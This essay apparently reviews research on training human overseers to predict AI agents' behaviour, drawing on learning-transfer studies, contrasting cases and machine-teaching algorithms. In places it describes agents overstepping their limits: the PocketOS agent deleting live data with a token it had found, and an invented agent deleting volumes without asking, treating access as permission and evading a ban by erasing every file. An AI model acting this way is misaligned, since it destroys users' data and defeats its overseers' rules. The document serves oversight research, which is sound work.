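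Barnett and Ceci's dimensions describe the learner's situation, but they don't cover whether the lesson itself still holds, which matters to overseers. Converging rays will always solve the tumour problem, but a lesson about an agent can become outdated or apply only to some tools. For instance, Claude Opus 4.6's caution in coding tests was a poor guide to its behaviour in a graphical interface. An overseer who learned from those tests that the model was cautious, and remembered to apply that lesson to a web dashboard, could still predict wrongly.

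Results from testing overseers on a new agent months after training are especially hard to interpret. A wrong prediction could mean that the overseer forgot the lesson, failed to think of it, or applied it correctly to an agent that behaves differently. A trainer can separate these causes by testing some overseers on the old agent after several months and others on the new agent straight after training.

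### Training a capacity and teaching a principle

Research on cognitive training provides the strongest support for Detterman's scepticism. *Cognitive Training* defines this training as the use of cognitive tasks or intellectually demanding activities to enhance general cognitive ability. For example, someone might practise holding lists in mind in the hope of reasoning better in general.

Sala and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, pooled the results of earlier meta-analyses in a second-order meta-analysis. People who trained their working memory got better at other memory tasks, but far transfer, to abilities such as reasoning or language, was small or absent. It disappeared once the analysis allowed for placebo effects and for journals' preference for positive results. The more recent *Cognitive Training* reports a null overall far-transfer effect and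 little or no real difference between types of training. Sala and Gobet, in *Working memory training in typically developing children*, found that children's gains on other memory tasks were proportional to how similar those tasks were to the ones they had practised, which fits Thorndike and Woodworth's work.

These results count against any course meant to make overseers more vigilant or better at critical thinking through games and drills, but they are much weaker evidence about courses that teach people something they can use.

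Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, taught people the law of large numbers, the principle that a large sample usually reflects the whole population better than a small one. After a brief session, people used statistical reasoning more often and more effectively on everyday problems. One such problem is why a person who has had a superb meal at a restaurant tends to be disappointed on returning (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *Education and a Civil Society*). The superb meal was probably better than the restaurant's average, so the next one is likely to be worse. Teachers can teach this reasoning in under an hour, using either abstract examples about coloured balls in an urn or concrete everyday problems.

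Fong and colleagues also tested people who had no reason to think of the lesson. They telephoned students from a statistics course at home, at the start or the end of term, with what sounded like a survey about sport. Students called at the end of term gave more statistical answers to some of the questions. Unlike most of the tumour experiments, this one tested the effect of a real course in a different setting.

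Longer education can have similar effects if it teaches the right content. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett's *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* compared graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry. Training in psychology and medicine greatly improved students' reasoning about statistics and confounded variables in everyday problems, whereas training in chemistry had no effect on the types of reasoning tested. Chemistry is also demanding, so mental effort alone cannot explain the gain. Psychologists and doctors constantly have to draw conclusions from variable, messy evidence about people, which chemists seldom do.

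The example closest to an overseer's work comes from forecasting. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a course in a four-year series of tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, in which volunteers estimated the probability of political and economic events. The course took less than an hour and taught volunteers, among other things, to start from how often similar events (the comparison class) had happened before.

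Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster who gave 80% to an event scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Forecasters who took the course scored 6 to 11% better than those who did not, a modest but consistent gain for such a short lesson. If untrained forecasters averaged 0.20, trained ones would average between 0.178 and 0.188. Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that this kind of training improved both calibration (events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time) and resolution (the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't). Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls the course a rare exception among attempts to train people out of their biases.

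The forecasters could not have memorised the answers, because the events had not happened yet. But their task was easier than routine oversight in one respect, because every tournament question required a probability and so they did not have to notice when careful forecasting was needed. Overseers get the same help in a prediction task, but not when they are reading logs in their ordinary work.

Identical elements plausibly explain why an hour on the law of large numbers carries over to new situations when weeks of memory practice do not. Someone who practises remembering lists develops tricks that help with few other tasks. A principle is an element that many situations can share, provided that the learner sees where it applies. Fong and colleagues argue that people already have a rough, intuitive version of the law of large numbers, so a teacher can improve on something they already use.

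Overseers may have no intuitive rule of this kind about agents, or they may have a misleading one, such as expecting an agent to respond to a refusal as a colleague would. A course would have to supply a rule that lets them predict what the agent will do, such as "when this agent lacks access, it looks for another key", rather than a general warning such as "stay alert, because AI makes mistakes". A trainer can check such a rule against the agent's behaviour, but it is much less general than the law of large numbers, and the next model may not follow it. Starting from how often an agent has done something in similar sessions is likely to remain good advice for longer, although it requires records of those sessions.

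### A fair test of overseer training

Doing well on a course is poor evidence of being ready for the job. The National Academies point out that people can perform a task well in training and later find that what they learned is not enough for day-to-day work. To find out whether a course on blocked agents works in cases it didn't cover, a trainer needs a test that differs from the course in relevant ways.

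The trainer should reserve whole types of obstacle for the test, such as a full disk or an exhausted budget, and keep them out of every lesson and practice quiz. If the course covered missing passwords, a test case that changes only the name of the database will not reveal much. Holyoak and Koh's design is a good model for choosing test cases. Some should look like the training cases but lead the agent to act differently, and others should look different but lead it to do the same thing. An overseer who has learned only how the training cases look will do badly on both.

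Any test of the training also needs a control group. In the tumour experiments, about one person in ten found the solution without any story, so researchers could subtract that baseline. In a prediction task with four possible answers, guessing would score 25%, and sensible people with no training might do far better. The control group should spend the same amount of time on something plausible, such as reading ordinary logs of the same agent. Catrambone and Holyoak similarly asked students who did not compare the stories to summarise them a second time, so that both groups would do about as much work.

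A trainer would learn very little from a quiz at the end of the day, given how far performance in the tumour experiments fell after half an hour on something else. The test should come weeks later, during ordinary work if possible, and someone other than the course instructor should run it. A delay alone would not be enough, because being in the same room with the same teacher could remind people of the lesson.

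The scoring has to count false alarms as well as hits, because training can make overseers more suspicious without making them more accurate. In a hypothetical test of 20 cases, the agent misbehaves in 10. Untrained overseers predict misbehaviour in 6 of the 10 bad cases and 3 of the good ones. Trained overseers predict it in 9 of the bad cases and 6 of the good ones. Counting only hits would show a rise from 60% to 90%, but both groups are right in 13 of the 20 cases.

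The test must also be large enough. Sala and colleagues warn that a significant effect in a small study has a good chance of being a false positive. If each overseer made one prediction, a trainer would need roughly 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% correct. Asking each person for 20 predictions would reduce that number, but if all 20 cases involved full disks, the test still wouldn't measure how well overseers predict what the agent does when its budget runs out.

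Nobody should tell the overseers that the course is relevant, at least at first. Even asking for a prediction is a mild hint, so some overseers should just watch sessions and speak up when they expect trouble. Afterwards the trainer can mention the course and let everyone try again, as Gick and Holyoak did. If scores stay low, people never learned the lesson, have forgotten it, or cannot apply it. If scores jump, they know the lesson but need help thinking of it in time. An on-screen reminder when the agent meets an obstacle might then help more than another day of teaching, although overseers may stop caring about reminders that appear too often, as one developer did with permission requests.

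## Contrasting cases: learning where a boundary lies

A timely reminder helps only overseers who have learned the right lesson, and a single incident rarely makes that lesson clear. At PocketOS, the agent used a token it had found rather than been given, the data was live, the deletion took effect at once, and no written rule clearly covered it. Because these features occurred together, someone who knows only this incident can't tell which of them affected what the agent did. A clear ban might have stopped the agent, or the agent might have found a way around it. Contrasting cases help a learner find out by changing one feature at a time.

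### Why two cases are better than one

The psychologist Dedre Gentner attributes the benefit of comparison to structural alignment, in which people match the parts of two cases by the role each part plays. Suppose an overseer reads about a coding agent that uses a database password from a stray file, and then about the travel-booking agent that charges a colleague's card. The password and the card look different, but each is someone else's means of access, which the agent uses to get past an obstacle.

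Once the overseer has matched the corresponding parts of the two cases, the shared pattern is easier to see. The overseer can also use one case to predict the other. If the coding agent left the borrowed password out of its final summary, the travel agent may not mention the borrowed card. Some differences also become more noticeable, such as the coding agent using the password to open a test database while the travel agent used the card to spend real money. Psychologists call these alignable differences because they concern parts that correspond. People tend to remember them better than details with no counterpart in the other case.

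*Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) describes a demonstration by Namy, Gentner and Clepper. Four-year-olds learned the invented word "blicket" from either one hat or two (a baseball cap and a fedora). Those who had seen two hats were more willing to call a sombrero a blicket than to call an igloo one, even though the igloo was similar in shape and colour. Those who had seen only one hat remained unsure what the word meant, because a single hat doesn't show whether the word refers to its shape, colour or use.

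Comparison can also lead people to the wrong pattern. A child who compares a bicycle with a tricycle may notice that both have circles and metal frames, and group them with a pair of glasses rather than a skateboard. An overseer comparing two agent transcripts might similarly focus on a superficial similarity, such as both agents having apologised.

Variation theory, which the Swedish educational researcher Ference Marton developed, concerns what people notice in the first place. According to the theory, a person notices a feature when it varies while the rest stays fixed. Someone who has only watched an agent work on test systems has no reason to think of "test system" as a feature at all. Booth, Sharma and colleagues, in *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning*, give the order in which the theory says people should meet examples:

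1. **Repetition:** nothing changes, so the learner sees the same situation several times.
2. **Contrast:** the feature of interest changes and everything else stays the same.
3. **Generalisation:** that feature stays fixed while other things change.
4. **Fusion:** everything varies, as it does in ordinary work.

### Unlike cases and near misses

People can compare different cases that share a principle, such as the password and the payment card, or similar cases that differ in one feature, which psychologists call near misses. Comparing different cases helps a learner see how widely a lesson applies. An overseer who has studied only databases may think the lesson is about databases. Near misses help a learner see where the lesson stops applying. Without them, the overseer may expect an agent to misuse every token it holds.

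Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003) studied dissimilar cases in negotiation training. One strategy in this line of research is the contingent contract, whose terms depend on how an uncertain event turns out. For instance, two companies that disagree about how well a product will sell can agree on a price that rises with sales. According to Booth and colleagues' summary of the results, novices who compared two cases were better at forming a general description and applying it elsewhere than those who studied the cases separately. Asking people to describe what the cases had in common helped most.

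The size of the benefit varied. Alfieri and colleagues calculate that in one of these experiments, 64 people who compared cases outperformed 64 who did not by 0.58 standard deviations. In another, 40 people who compared cases outperformed 80 who did something else by only 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. A later study by Gentner's group found an advantage of 0.51 among professional management consultants, so the benefit is not confined to beginners. Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson warned that people often fail to compare two cases usefully unless prompted, even when the cases are next to each other.

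In an older experiment by Dibble, which used similar cases, adults had to learn names for the letters of an unfamiliar alphabet. Beforehand, some spent 10 minutes contrasting each letter with every other letter, others spent 12 minutes copying the letters, and a third group did neither. *A Time for Telling* (Schwartz and Bransford, 1998) reports that those who had contrasted the letters learned the names significantly faster, while those who had copied them learned no faster than the third group. Copying a letter requires close attention to it but doesn't show which stroke distinguishes it from a similar letter.

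### Predicting the result of a new experiment

Schwartz and Bransford tested whether contrasting cases also help with ideas, using a test close to a prediction task. College students studied simplified data from classic experiments on memory. In one data set, people recalled a story about a visit to the doctor. They tended to forget unusual details but remembered that the patient had forgotten his wallet, because not having it got in the way of the visit.

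About a week after the teaching ended, students read about a new experiment and predicted its results. Its participants would read a vague passage, with or without the title "Washing Clothes", and then recall it. A student who had understood the wallet example might predict that readers who saw the title would remember a warning about red items, which can ruin a wash. The researchers counted how many of the concepts each student used correctly in specific predictions.

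In the first experiment, 21 students each analysed the raw data for one set of concepts and read a description of the findings for another. They then heard a lecture on both sets. They scored 93% on a true-or-false test, with little sign of a difference between the sets. But their predictions drew mainly on the concepts whose data they had analysed. As in the tumour experiments, people could know an idea but not think of it when a new problem required it.

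The third experiment is the most informative, because it took place in class and all 36 students worked for the same amount of time. One group analysed the cases and heard a lecture, and made 43.8% of the possible predictions about the concepts being compared. A second group analysed the cases twice without a lecture and made 16.7%. The remaining students summarised a chapter on the same ideas and heard the lecture, and made 14.6%. Neither the cases nor the lecture helped much alone, and even patterns that the students had found in the data themselves were of limited use without an explanation of why they occurred.

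These percentages are rough because each group had only about 12 students. The scoring also credited correct predictions without penalizing wrong ones, although the researchers saw very few misapplied concepts. The results still give trainers a good reason to follow a set of contrasting agent sessions with an explanation of what the sessions have in common.

### The same cases with different tasks

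In the 1998 experiments, the groups differed in both the materials they studied and what they did with them. In *Practicing Versus Inventing With Contrasting Cases*, Schwartz, Chase and colleagues (2011) gave everyone the same materials. The students were eighth graders, mostly 13 or 14 years old, learning about density from a worksheet about companies that transport clowns by bus. Each company had two buses of different sizes but packed both equally tightly. Two buses from different companies held the same number of clowns but had different amounts of space, a near miss which showed that the number of clowns alone does not determine how crowded a bus is.

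One group learned the formula for density and then applied it to the buses. The other group had to invent its own measure of crowdedness and heard the standard explanation only after four such exercises. The next day, students redrew the worksheet from memory. Later they had to describe the stretchiness of trampolines, a new topic that also depends on a ratio.

| Result | First experiment, own measure | First experiment, formula first | Second experiment, own measure | Second experiment, formula first |
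|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redrew the equal ratios | 75.5% | 52.3% | 58.6% | 38.4% |
| Redrew surface details | 27.1% | 31.3% | 33.1% | 28.5% |
| Used a ratio for the trampolines | 53.5% | 23.0% | 50.9% | 23.3% |
| Solved ordinary word problems | 70.1% | 75.2% | 64.8% | 66.4% |

The experiments had 128 and 120 students. In both, the students who learned the formula first missed the pattern that the cases shared. They had not simply paid less attention, because they did about as well as the other group on surface details and word problems. Video from the second experiment suggests that they missed the pattern because they mostly worked through one company at a time. Pairs of students who already had the formula moved their attention between companies 6 times on average, compared with about 20 times for pairs who had to find their own measure.

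Well-designed cases are therefore not enough if the learner treats each as a separate exercise. An overseer who starts with the rule "this agent asks before touching live data" might check it against five sessions one by one without looking at how they differ. The students also had an advantage over overseers, because density is an exact ratio that holds for every bus, while an agent's behaviour may not follow such a simple rule.

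### What the combined evidence covers

Alfieri and colleagues combined 57 experiments in a meta-analysis and found that people who compared cases scored 0.50 standard deviations higher on average than those who did not (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.56). If scores follow a normal curve, the average person who compared cases would outscore about 69% of those who did not. Some control groups studied the same cases one after another, but others had ordinary lessons or no teaching at all, so part of the benefit comes from measuring against these weaker alternatives.

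Alfieri and colleagues examined 15 factors and found four that were reliably associated with more learning: asking people to find similarities, giving the principle after the comparison, using perceptual material such as pictures, and testing people immediately. Unnecessary detail in the cases did not reliably change the benefit, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to use real agent transcripts.

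The advice to ask for similarities may not suit an overseer looking for a boundary, who has to find a difference. Only one of the 57 experiments asked any learners to look for differences alone, and overall its comparison groups did no better than the alternative. So the meta-analysis provides much stronger evidence for comparing unlike cases than for using near misses.

The evidence for giving the principle afterwards is also weaker than the number of experiments suggests. Only the three experiments by Schwartz and Bransford gave it afterwards in all their comparisons, and they were small and had some of the largest effects in the analysis, between 1.46 and 1.77. The advantage on immediate tests is also a concern, because overseers may need a lesson months after the course. The trampoline results are more reassuring, because the gap between the groups was still large three weeks after teaching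 ended.

### Mixing cases during practice

A trainer can also encourage comparison by mixing sessions in which the agent asks for permission with sessions in which it acts alone, rather than finishing all of the first kind before starting the second. An overseer then often sees one kind straight after the other. Brunmair and Richter's 2019 meta-analysis found that mixing categories helped on average, but the benefit depended on the material. It was larger for telling painters' styles apart than for mathematical problems, and people learned words better when they studied one category at a time.

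A plausible reason is that mixing categories draws attention to how they differ, while practising one category at a time draws attention to what its examples share. If so, mixing should help most when an overseer has a rough idea of each kind of session but confuses them. A beginner who doesn't yet know what a permission request looks like may do better studying several in a row.

Showing cases in pairs during a quiz may not help. In the usual classification exercise, learners guess an item's category and then find out whether they were right. Patterson and Kurtz (2020), in *Comparison-Based Learning of Relational Categories (You’ll Never Guess)*, report that showing two items of the same category together in this exercise gave no advantage over showing the same number of items one at a time. They suspect that guessing and comparing interfere with each other. Many prediction exercises for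 overseers would work this way, so a trainer may need to set aside separate time for comparing sessions.

### Applying the theories to robots

Booth and colleagues applied structural alignment and variation theory to research on people who teach robots or learn how robots behave. They reviewed 35 papers to see whether each one's method happened to use either theory. None followed the full sequence from repetition to fusion. Booth and colleagues propose that following it would help people predict robots, but they did not test this experimentally.

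Some of the studies they reviewed are relevant to the proposal. Dragan and Srinivasa showed people a robot moving towards various goals under a single policy. This improved people's predictions, but less than expected. In the test, people had to choose between movements produced by three different policies, although they had seen only one in training. Booth and colleagues suggest that seeing different policies first might have helped. This is reasonable, but nobody has compared the two orders. In another study, Sequeira and Gervasio found that too much variation left people confused about what an agent could do, while too little led them to overestimate or underestimate its abilities.

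Showing people only extremes can also mislead them. Booth and colleagues imagine a factory robot whose human co-worker has seen how far its arm can reach. The arm seldom extends that far, so the worker stays farther away than necessary and the two work together less efficiently. An overseer who has studied only disasters may similarly interrupt an agent during harmless work, so the training cases should also include ordinary sessions near the boundary.

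The theory's terms can overlap. Booth and colleagues describe showing one robot policy in different environments as contrast in some of the papers and as generalisation in others, depending on which aspect they treat as the focus. A trainer therefore has to decide what the overseer needs to learn. To learn what one agent responds to, the overseer should see the same agent in situations that differ by one feature. If a new model is about to replace the old one, showing both models in the same situation makes more sense.

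### An invented set of agent cases

The following set of cases, including the agent's behaviour, is invented. In the starting version, an agent is repairing a test system when its login fails. The user has given it a token that works for the storage service. Deleting a volume and creating a new one would clear the fault. According to the service's help page, which the agent has read, users can restore a deleted volume for 48 hours. The written rules do not mention deletion. The agent deletes the volume without asking. The trainer then makes four more versions, each differing from the starting version in one feature.

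| What the trainer changes | What the agent does | What an overseer can learn from the pair |
|---|---|---|
| The help page describes deletion as permanent | Deletes the volume without asking | On a test system, this agent does not become more cautious when it cannot undo an action |
| The agent finds the token in an unrelated file | Deletes the volume without asking | The agent treats having access as having permission |
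| The volume holds customers' live data | Asks the user first | The change from test to live data moves the agent from acting alone to asking |
| A written rule forbids deleting volumes | Keeps the volume but erases every file on it | The agent follows the wording of the ban but not its purpose |

Only the pair with live data shows a boundary between asking and acting alone, but the other pairs are just as useful. Someone who expects an agent to behave like a careful colleague would probably predict more caution when a deletion is permanent or the token belongs to someone else. Seeing that the agent acts the same way corrects that expectation. The pair with the ban shows why an overseer should predict the specific action and not just whether the agent will obey. An overseer could correctly predict that the agent would leave the volume in place and still fail to foresee the loss of the data.

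The pair about reversibility works only because the agent has read the help page. If the service changed its policy without telling anyone, the agent would have no reason to behave differently, even if the result were much worse. A trainer could use such a case to teach overseers about the stakes, but they would learn nothing from it about what the agent takes into account.

The table also assumes that the agent does the same thing every time, which a language-model agent may not. If it asks permission half the time in both versions of a pair, single runs of the two versions will differ half the time, and the learner will then see a boundary that doesn't exist. The trainer should run each version perhaps 20 times and show how often the agent asked. Repetition, the first step in variation theory, is useful here because the overseer needs to know how much the agent's behaviour varies when nothing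 has changed.

Two long transcripts that differ in one line are tedious to compare, so the layout should help the reader match them. *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues, 2025) describes Mocha, a tool for people who label text to train a model. Mocha shows them new sentences that closely resemble ones they have already labelled but are likely to need a different label, with unchanged words in grey and changed words in black. The 18 people who tried it reported that it improved their understanding of the model and the data, and they labelled text more efficiently. The same layout would suit paired agent sessions, though these reports are not evidence that participants could predict the model better.

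After the pairs, the trainer can teach generalisation by keeping the live data and changing the task, for example to updating a public website or paying for a real flight. If the agent asks first in those cases too, the overseer has grounds for a broader rule. If it asks only about databases, the boundary is narrower than the first pair suggested.

### Gaps in a set of cases

In all five versions, the agent has trouble logging in and types commands rather than clicking through a web page. An overseer could study all five thoroughly without wondering whether the interface matters. Yet it did matter with Claude Opus 4.6, which was less careful in a graphical interface than its coding tests suggested. According to variation theory, learners are unlikely to notice a feature that never varies. They may then unknowingly apply what they have learned where it doesn't hold.

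Features can also interact. The invented agent asked before deleting live data when the user had given it the token, and the source of the token made no difference on a test system. These cases don't show that the agent always asks before deleting live data, because none of them combines live data with a token the agent found. In that case it might delete the volume without asking, which is close to what happened at PocketOS.

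Four features with two values each produce 2⁴ = 16 versions, and 32 pairs of versions that differ in exactly one feature. The table uses five of the versions and four of the pairs. Adding every version that differs from the starting point in two features would bring the total to 11 and show how any two features interact there, but not whether a third feature alters the result. With ten features, there are 1,024 versions, or 56 if the trainer stops at two changes. A computer could run them all in a sandbox, but few overseers would have time to study even 56 sessions closely, so someone has to choose which ones to show them.

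The most basic difficulty is that the designer must already suspect which features matter. Variation theory gives an order for presenting features but no way to find them, and Booth and colleagues expect that finding them will require a lot of experimenting. Incident reports, developers' test results and sessions that surprised experienced users are good places to start. Even so, a course written the day before the PocketOS deletion would probably not have varied how much access a token gave, since Crane believed his token was for managing web domains.

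If the same person designs the course and the test, any feature they overlook will be missing from both, and overseers will score well without having learned about it. A second designer who has not seen the course can reduce this risk, as can an algorithm that searches for situations where the agent's behaviour changes.

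## Choosing the cases by algorithm

An algorithm can choose teaching cases if it has a precise description of what the agent will do and of how people learn from watching it. Researchers have developed this approach furthest for simulated robots, in a field called machine teaching. A machine-teaching program looks for a small set of examples that will lead a learner to a particular idea. Here the examples are recordings of the robot at work, called demonstrations, and the idea is the robot's policy.

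### Reward weights

The robots in this research choose the actions that earn the highest total reward, which is a weighted sum of features of the situation. For a delivery robot, the features might be how many muddy squares it enters and how many steps it takes, and the weights set how much each counts. Anyone who has the weights and a map can work out which route the robot will take.

*Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) assumes that people can also reason from behaviour to weights, which computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning. For example, a manager who sees a new worker arrive on time every day concludes that the worker values punctuality, and expects them to be prompt for other events too. This kind of reasoning would be useful to overseers, because someone who has learned the weights can predict what the robot will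 do on a map that no lesson included.

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) argue in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it is hard for people to work out behaviour if a trainer just gives them the weights as a list of numbers. They cite a study suggesting that people understand a policy better when demonstrations accompany the numbers.

### What a mud square costs

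Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each step and an extra m points for entering a mud square, and the learner doesn't know m. On one map, the robot takes 2 extra steps to avoid a mud square, so m must be at least 2. On another map, the robot crosses a mud square when avoiding it would take 4 extra steps, so m is at most 4.

The general form of this reasoning is an inequality:

w · (μ_robot − μ_alternative) ≥ 0

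Here w is the list of weights, μ_robot counts how often each feature occurs on the robot's route, and μ_alternative counts the same features on a route it could have taken instead. In the mud example, the weights are −m for each mud square and −1 for each step. On the first map, the robot's route has one fewer mud square and two more steps than the direct route, so the inequality becomes (−m)(−1) + (−1)(2) ≥ 0, or m ≥ 2. This kind of inequality is called a half-space constraint because it divides the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side.

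Suppose the learner has watched a hundred ordinary deliveries instead. Most of the maps have no mud in the way, so the learner can't infer anything about m from them. On a few, the robot avoids mud when going around takes no extra steps, which shows only that m is at least 0. On others, it crosses mud when the detour would take 10 extra steps, so m is at most 10. That leaves a range of 0 to 10, and another hundred such deliveries would not narrow it. The two demonstrations near the boundary narrow the range to between 2 and 4. They also work as contrasting cases if the maps differ only in the length of the detour.

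Even a learner who has understood both demonstrations perfectly can't predict what the robot will do on some new maps. On a map with two mud squares and a detour of 6 extra steps, the penalty for crossing is between 4 and 8. The robot will cross if m is below 3 and go around if m is above 3. In general, it crosses when the number of extra steps per mud square is greater than m. The learner can therefore predict the robot's choice on any map where that number is below 2 or above 4.

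Someone who didn't know m could run the robot on the open case, which would cut the range in half. A teaching program already knows m, so it can choose a better case. If m is 3.4, the robot goes around the two mud squares in the open case, which leaves a range of 3 to 4. It also goes around three mud squares when the detour takes 10 extra steps, because crossing them counts as 10.2 steps. That leaves a range of about 3.33 to 4, so this case is the better one to show next.

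| Map | What the robot does | What this shows | Range left for m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mud square, 2 extra steps | Goes around | m is at least 2 | 2 or more |
| 1 mud square, 4 extra steps | Crosses | m is at most 4 | 2 to 4 |
| 3 mud squares, 10 extra steps | Goes around | m is at least 3.33 | 3.33 to 4 |
| 4 mud squares, 14 extra steps | Crosses | m is at most 3.5 | 3.33 to 3.5 |

The later maps need several mud squares because a detour on a grid always adds an even number of steps, so no map can have one mud square and a detour of 3.

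In the 2022 paper by Lee and colleagues, the delivery robot's penalty for mud is exactly 3. On the open map, crossing the mud and going around it would then carry the same total penalty, so the robot could do either. Such a tie makes a poor test question because neither answer is wrong. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, left such cases out of their grid-world test for this reason.

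### Starting from what the learner expects

An earlier algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching, lists the constraints from every possible demonstration and drops any that the others imply. It then repeatedly picks the demonstration that covers the most remaining constraints. The chosen cases would be enough for a perfect reasoner, but they are finely balanced. In the last row of the table, for example, the learner has to notice that 13.6 is less than 14.

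In 2021, Lee and colleagues suspected that people would find such cases hard, so they added easier ones and chose uncluttered maps that each resembled the one before. These maps improved people's predictions on difficult tests, but ordering the demonstrations from easy to hard had no strong effect.

Their 2022 method also takes into account what the learner expects to see. The older algorithm compares the robot's route with routes that depart from it by a single action, some of which make no sense, such as avoiding the mud on the way out and then walking through it on the way back. A person is more likely to compare the robot's route with the one they expected, which is called a counterfactual. The program finds informative demonstrations in four steps:

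1. It draws a sample of weights that the learner might currently believe in.
2. For each possible demonstration, it works out which route a robot with each of those weights would take.
3. It compares these expected routes with the real one and calculates which beliefs the demonstration would rule out.
4. It shows the demonstration that rules out the most, updates its estimate of the learner's beliefs, and starts again.

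After seeing the robot go around one mud square, for instance, a learner knows that it avoids mud but not how long a detour it would take to do so. Many of the beliefs the learner could still hold imply that the robot would also take a 4-step detour. Seeing it cross the mud instead would contradict all of those beliefs, so the program chooses that demonstration.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on 216 people. Participants learned about three simulated robots, each from five to seven demonstrations, and then predicted each robot's full route on six new maps. They knew which features mattered but not how much each one mattered. The researchers disguised mud and other objects as coloured shapes so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew about mud.

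Demonstrations chosen by counterfactuals raised the share of correct predictions on hard maps from 37% to 44% but lowered it on easy maps from 90% to 83%. The overall difference was not significant, and people found these demonstrations more effortful. The loss on easy maps came from one of the four groups, which saw surprising demonstrations involving all the features from the start and got 75% of the easy maps right. Another group also saw demonstrations chosen by counterfactuals, but met the features a few at a time, and got 91% right. A trainer who wants to surprise learners should probably make sure they can tell which feature caused the surprise.

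The program predicted well which maps people would find hard. It rated a map harder if fewer of the beliefs a learner might plausibly hold led to the correct route. People predicted the route correctly on 86% of the maps it rated easy, 71% of those it rated medium and 40% of those it rated hard. A trainer could use a measure like this to make sure a test includes enough hard cases, however the course was designed.

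### Checking what the learner has understood

The 2022 program relies on the assumption that people learn everything a demonstration could teach them. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) added tests during the lesson to check whether they had.

The program tracks the learner's likely beliefs with a particle filter, a large set of guesses that it adjusts as evidence comes in. Each guess, or particle, is one set of weights that the learner might think the robot uses, with a probability attached. When the learner sees the robot take 2 extra steps to avoid mud, the program lowers the probability of particles in which crossing the mud is less bad than taking 2 extra steps. The further a particle is from fitting the demonstration, the more its probability falls. The program does not delete these particles, because the learner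 may have missed the point. If the learner then predicts that the robot will cross the mud on a similar map, the program raises their probability again. If an answer conflicts badly with nearly all the particles, the program resets the whole set.

A lesson covers one group of related constraints, such as the lower and upper limits on the robot's penalty for crossing mud. After the demonstrations, the learner predicts the robot's route on a new map. If the prediction is wrong, the program shows the correct route and another demonstration aimed at the mistake, then gives another test. If the learner fails that too, the program continues with tests and corrections until the learner gets one right.

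Lee and colleagues compared three versions of the course, analysing 68 people in each group. One group saw only demonstrations, another also took tests and saw the correct answers, and the third had the full loop. The researchers measured regret, which is how much worse the predicted route would be for the robot than its best route. Average regret was 0.42 with demonstrations alone, 0.29 with tests and answers, and 0.24 with the full loop.

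The only significant difference was between the full loop and demonstrations alone, so the study does not show how much the particle filter or the extra demonstrations contributed. Most of the gain may have come from taking tests and seeing the answers. The groups had the same median number of demonstrations and tests, so the full loop didn't do better simply by giving people more material.

Most of the benefit came from the harder of the two robots, which could pick up a skateboard to travel more efficiently. Whether it should pick up the skateboard depends on how far away the skateboard is and how far the robot would still have to go after reaching it. Average regret for this robot fell from 0.62 to 0.33. People in the full loop did not rate their own understanding higher than the others did, so a trainer shouldn't rely on overseers to report whether a course has worked.

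Regret is a lenient measure for edge cases. If the penalty for each mud square equals 3.4 steps, someone who wrongly predicts that the robot will cross two mud squares rather than take 6 extra steps adds only 0.8 to their regret. Near any boundary, the two options score almost the same for the robot, so a person can have low regret and still be wrong about most edge cases. The difference may be much larger for the robot's owner, for instance if the robot is about to carry the mud into a hospital. An overseer's test should therefore also count correct predictions.

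Even with the better demonstrations, people in the 2022 study were wrong on more than half of the hard maps. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, concludes from this line of work that people's understanding of nuanced policies seems limited, even after several kinds of help. In Narayan's own study, 39 people took a similar course, and some of them also corrected wrong demonstrations. They did much better with the delivery robot than with the skateboard robot, which has to make finer trade-offs. Each robot has only three weights, so a policy with dozens of interacting features would probably be much harder to teach this way.

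### Showing the important moments

Two other methods choose moments when the agent's decision matters a great deal. Both use Q-values, which are the agent's estimates of the total reward it will get if it takes a particular action now.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a situation critical if the best action has a much higher Q-value than the average action. A self-driving car is in a critical state when the car in front brakes hard, but not when the road is empty. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, measure the gap between the best and worst actions instead:

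I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Their program runs the agent many times and makes short clips of the moments with the largest gaps. A second version also avoids clips that are too similar. The method is still in use, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses it as the baseline in its user study.

Important moments are often the wrong ones for teaching a boundary. Suppose the robot can only cross the mud or go around it, and crossing carries the same penalty as 3.4 extra steps. The two options differ by 1.4 when the detour takes 2 extra steps, by 0.6 when it takes 4, and by 16.6 when it takes 20. Both methods would therefore pick the map with the 20-step detour, where almost anyone could predict what the robot does, and pass over the other two maps, which together show that the penalty is between 2 and 4 steps.

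Both research teams mainly tested whether people could tell how good an agent was, rather than predict what it would do. Amir and Amir showed 40 people clips of agents playing a version of Pac-Man and asked which of two agents should play on their behalf. People chose the better agent more often after seeing important moments than after seeing random clips or the start of a game. The start of a game was especially misleading, apparently because the best agent took more risks early on. In an experiment with 48 other people, the version with more varied clips helped them distinguish the two agents closest in ability. People's confidence did not reliably follow their accuracy in either experiment.

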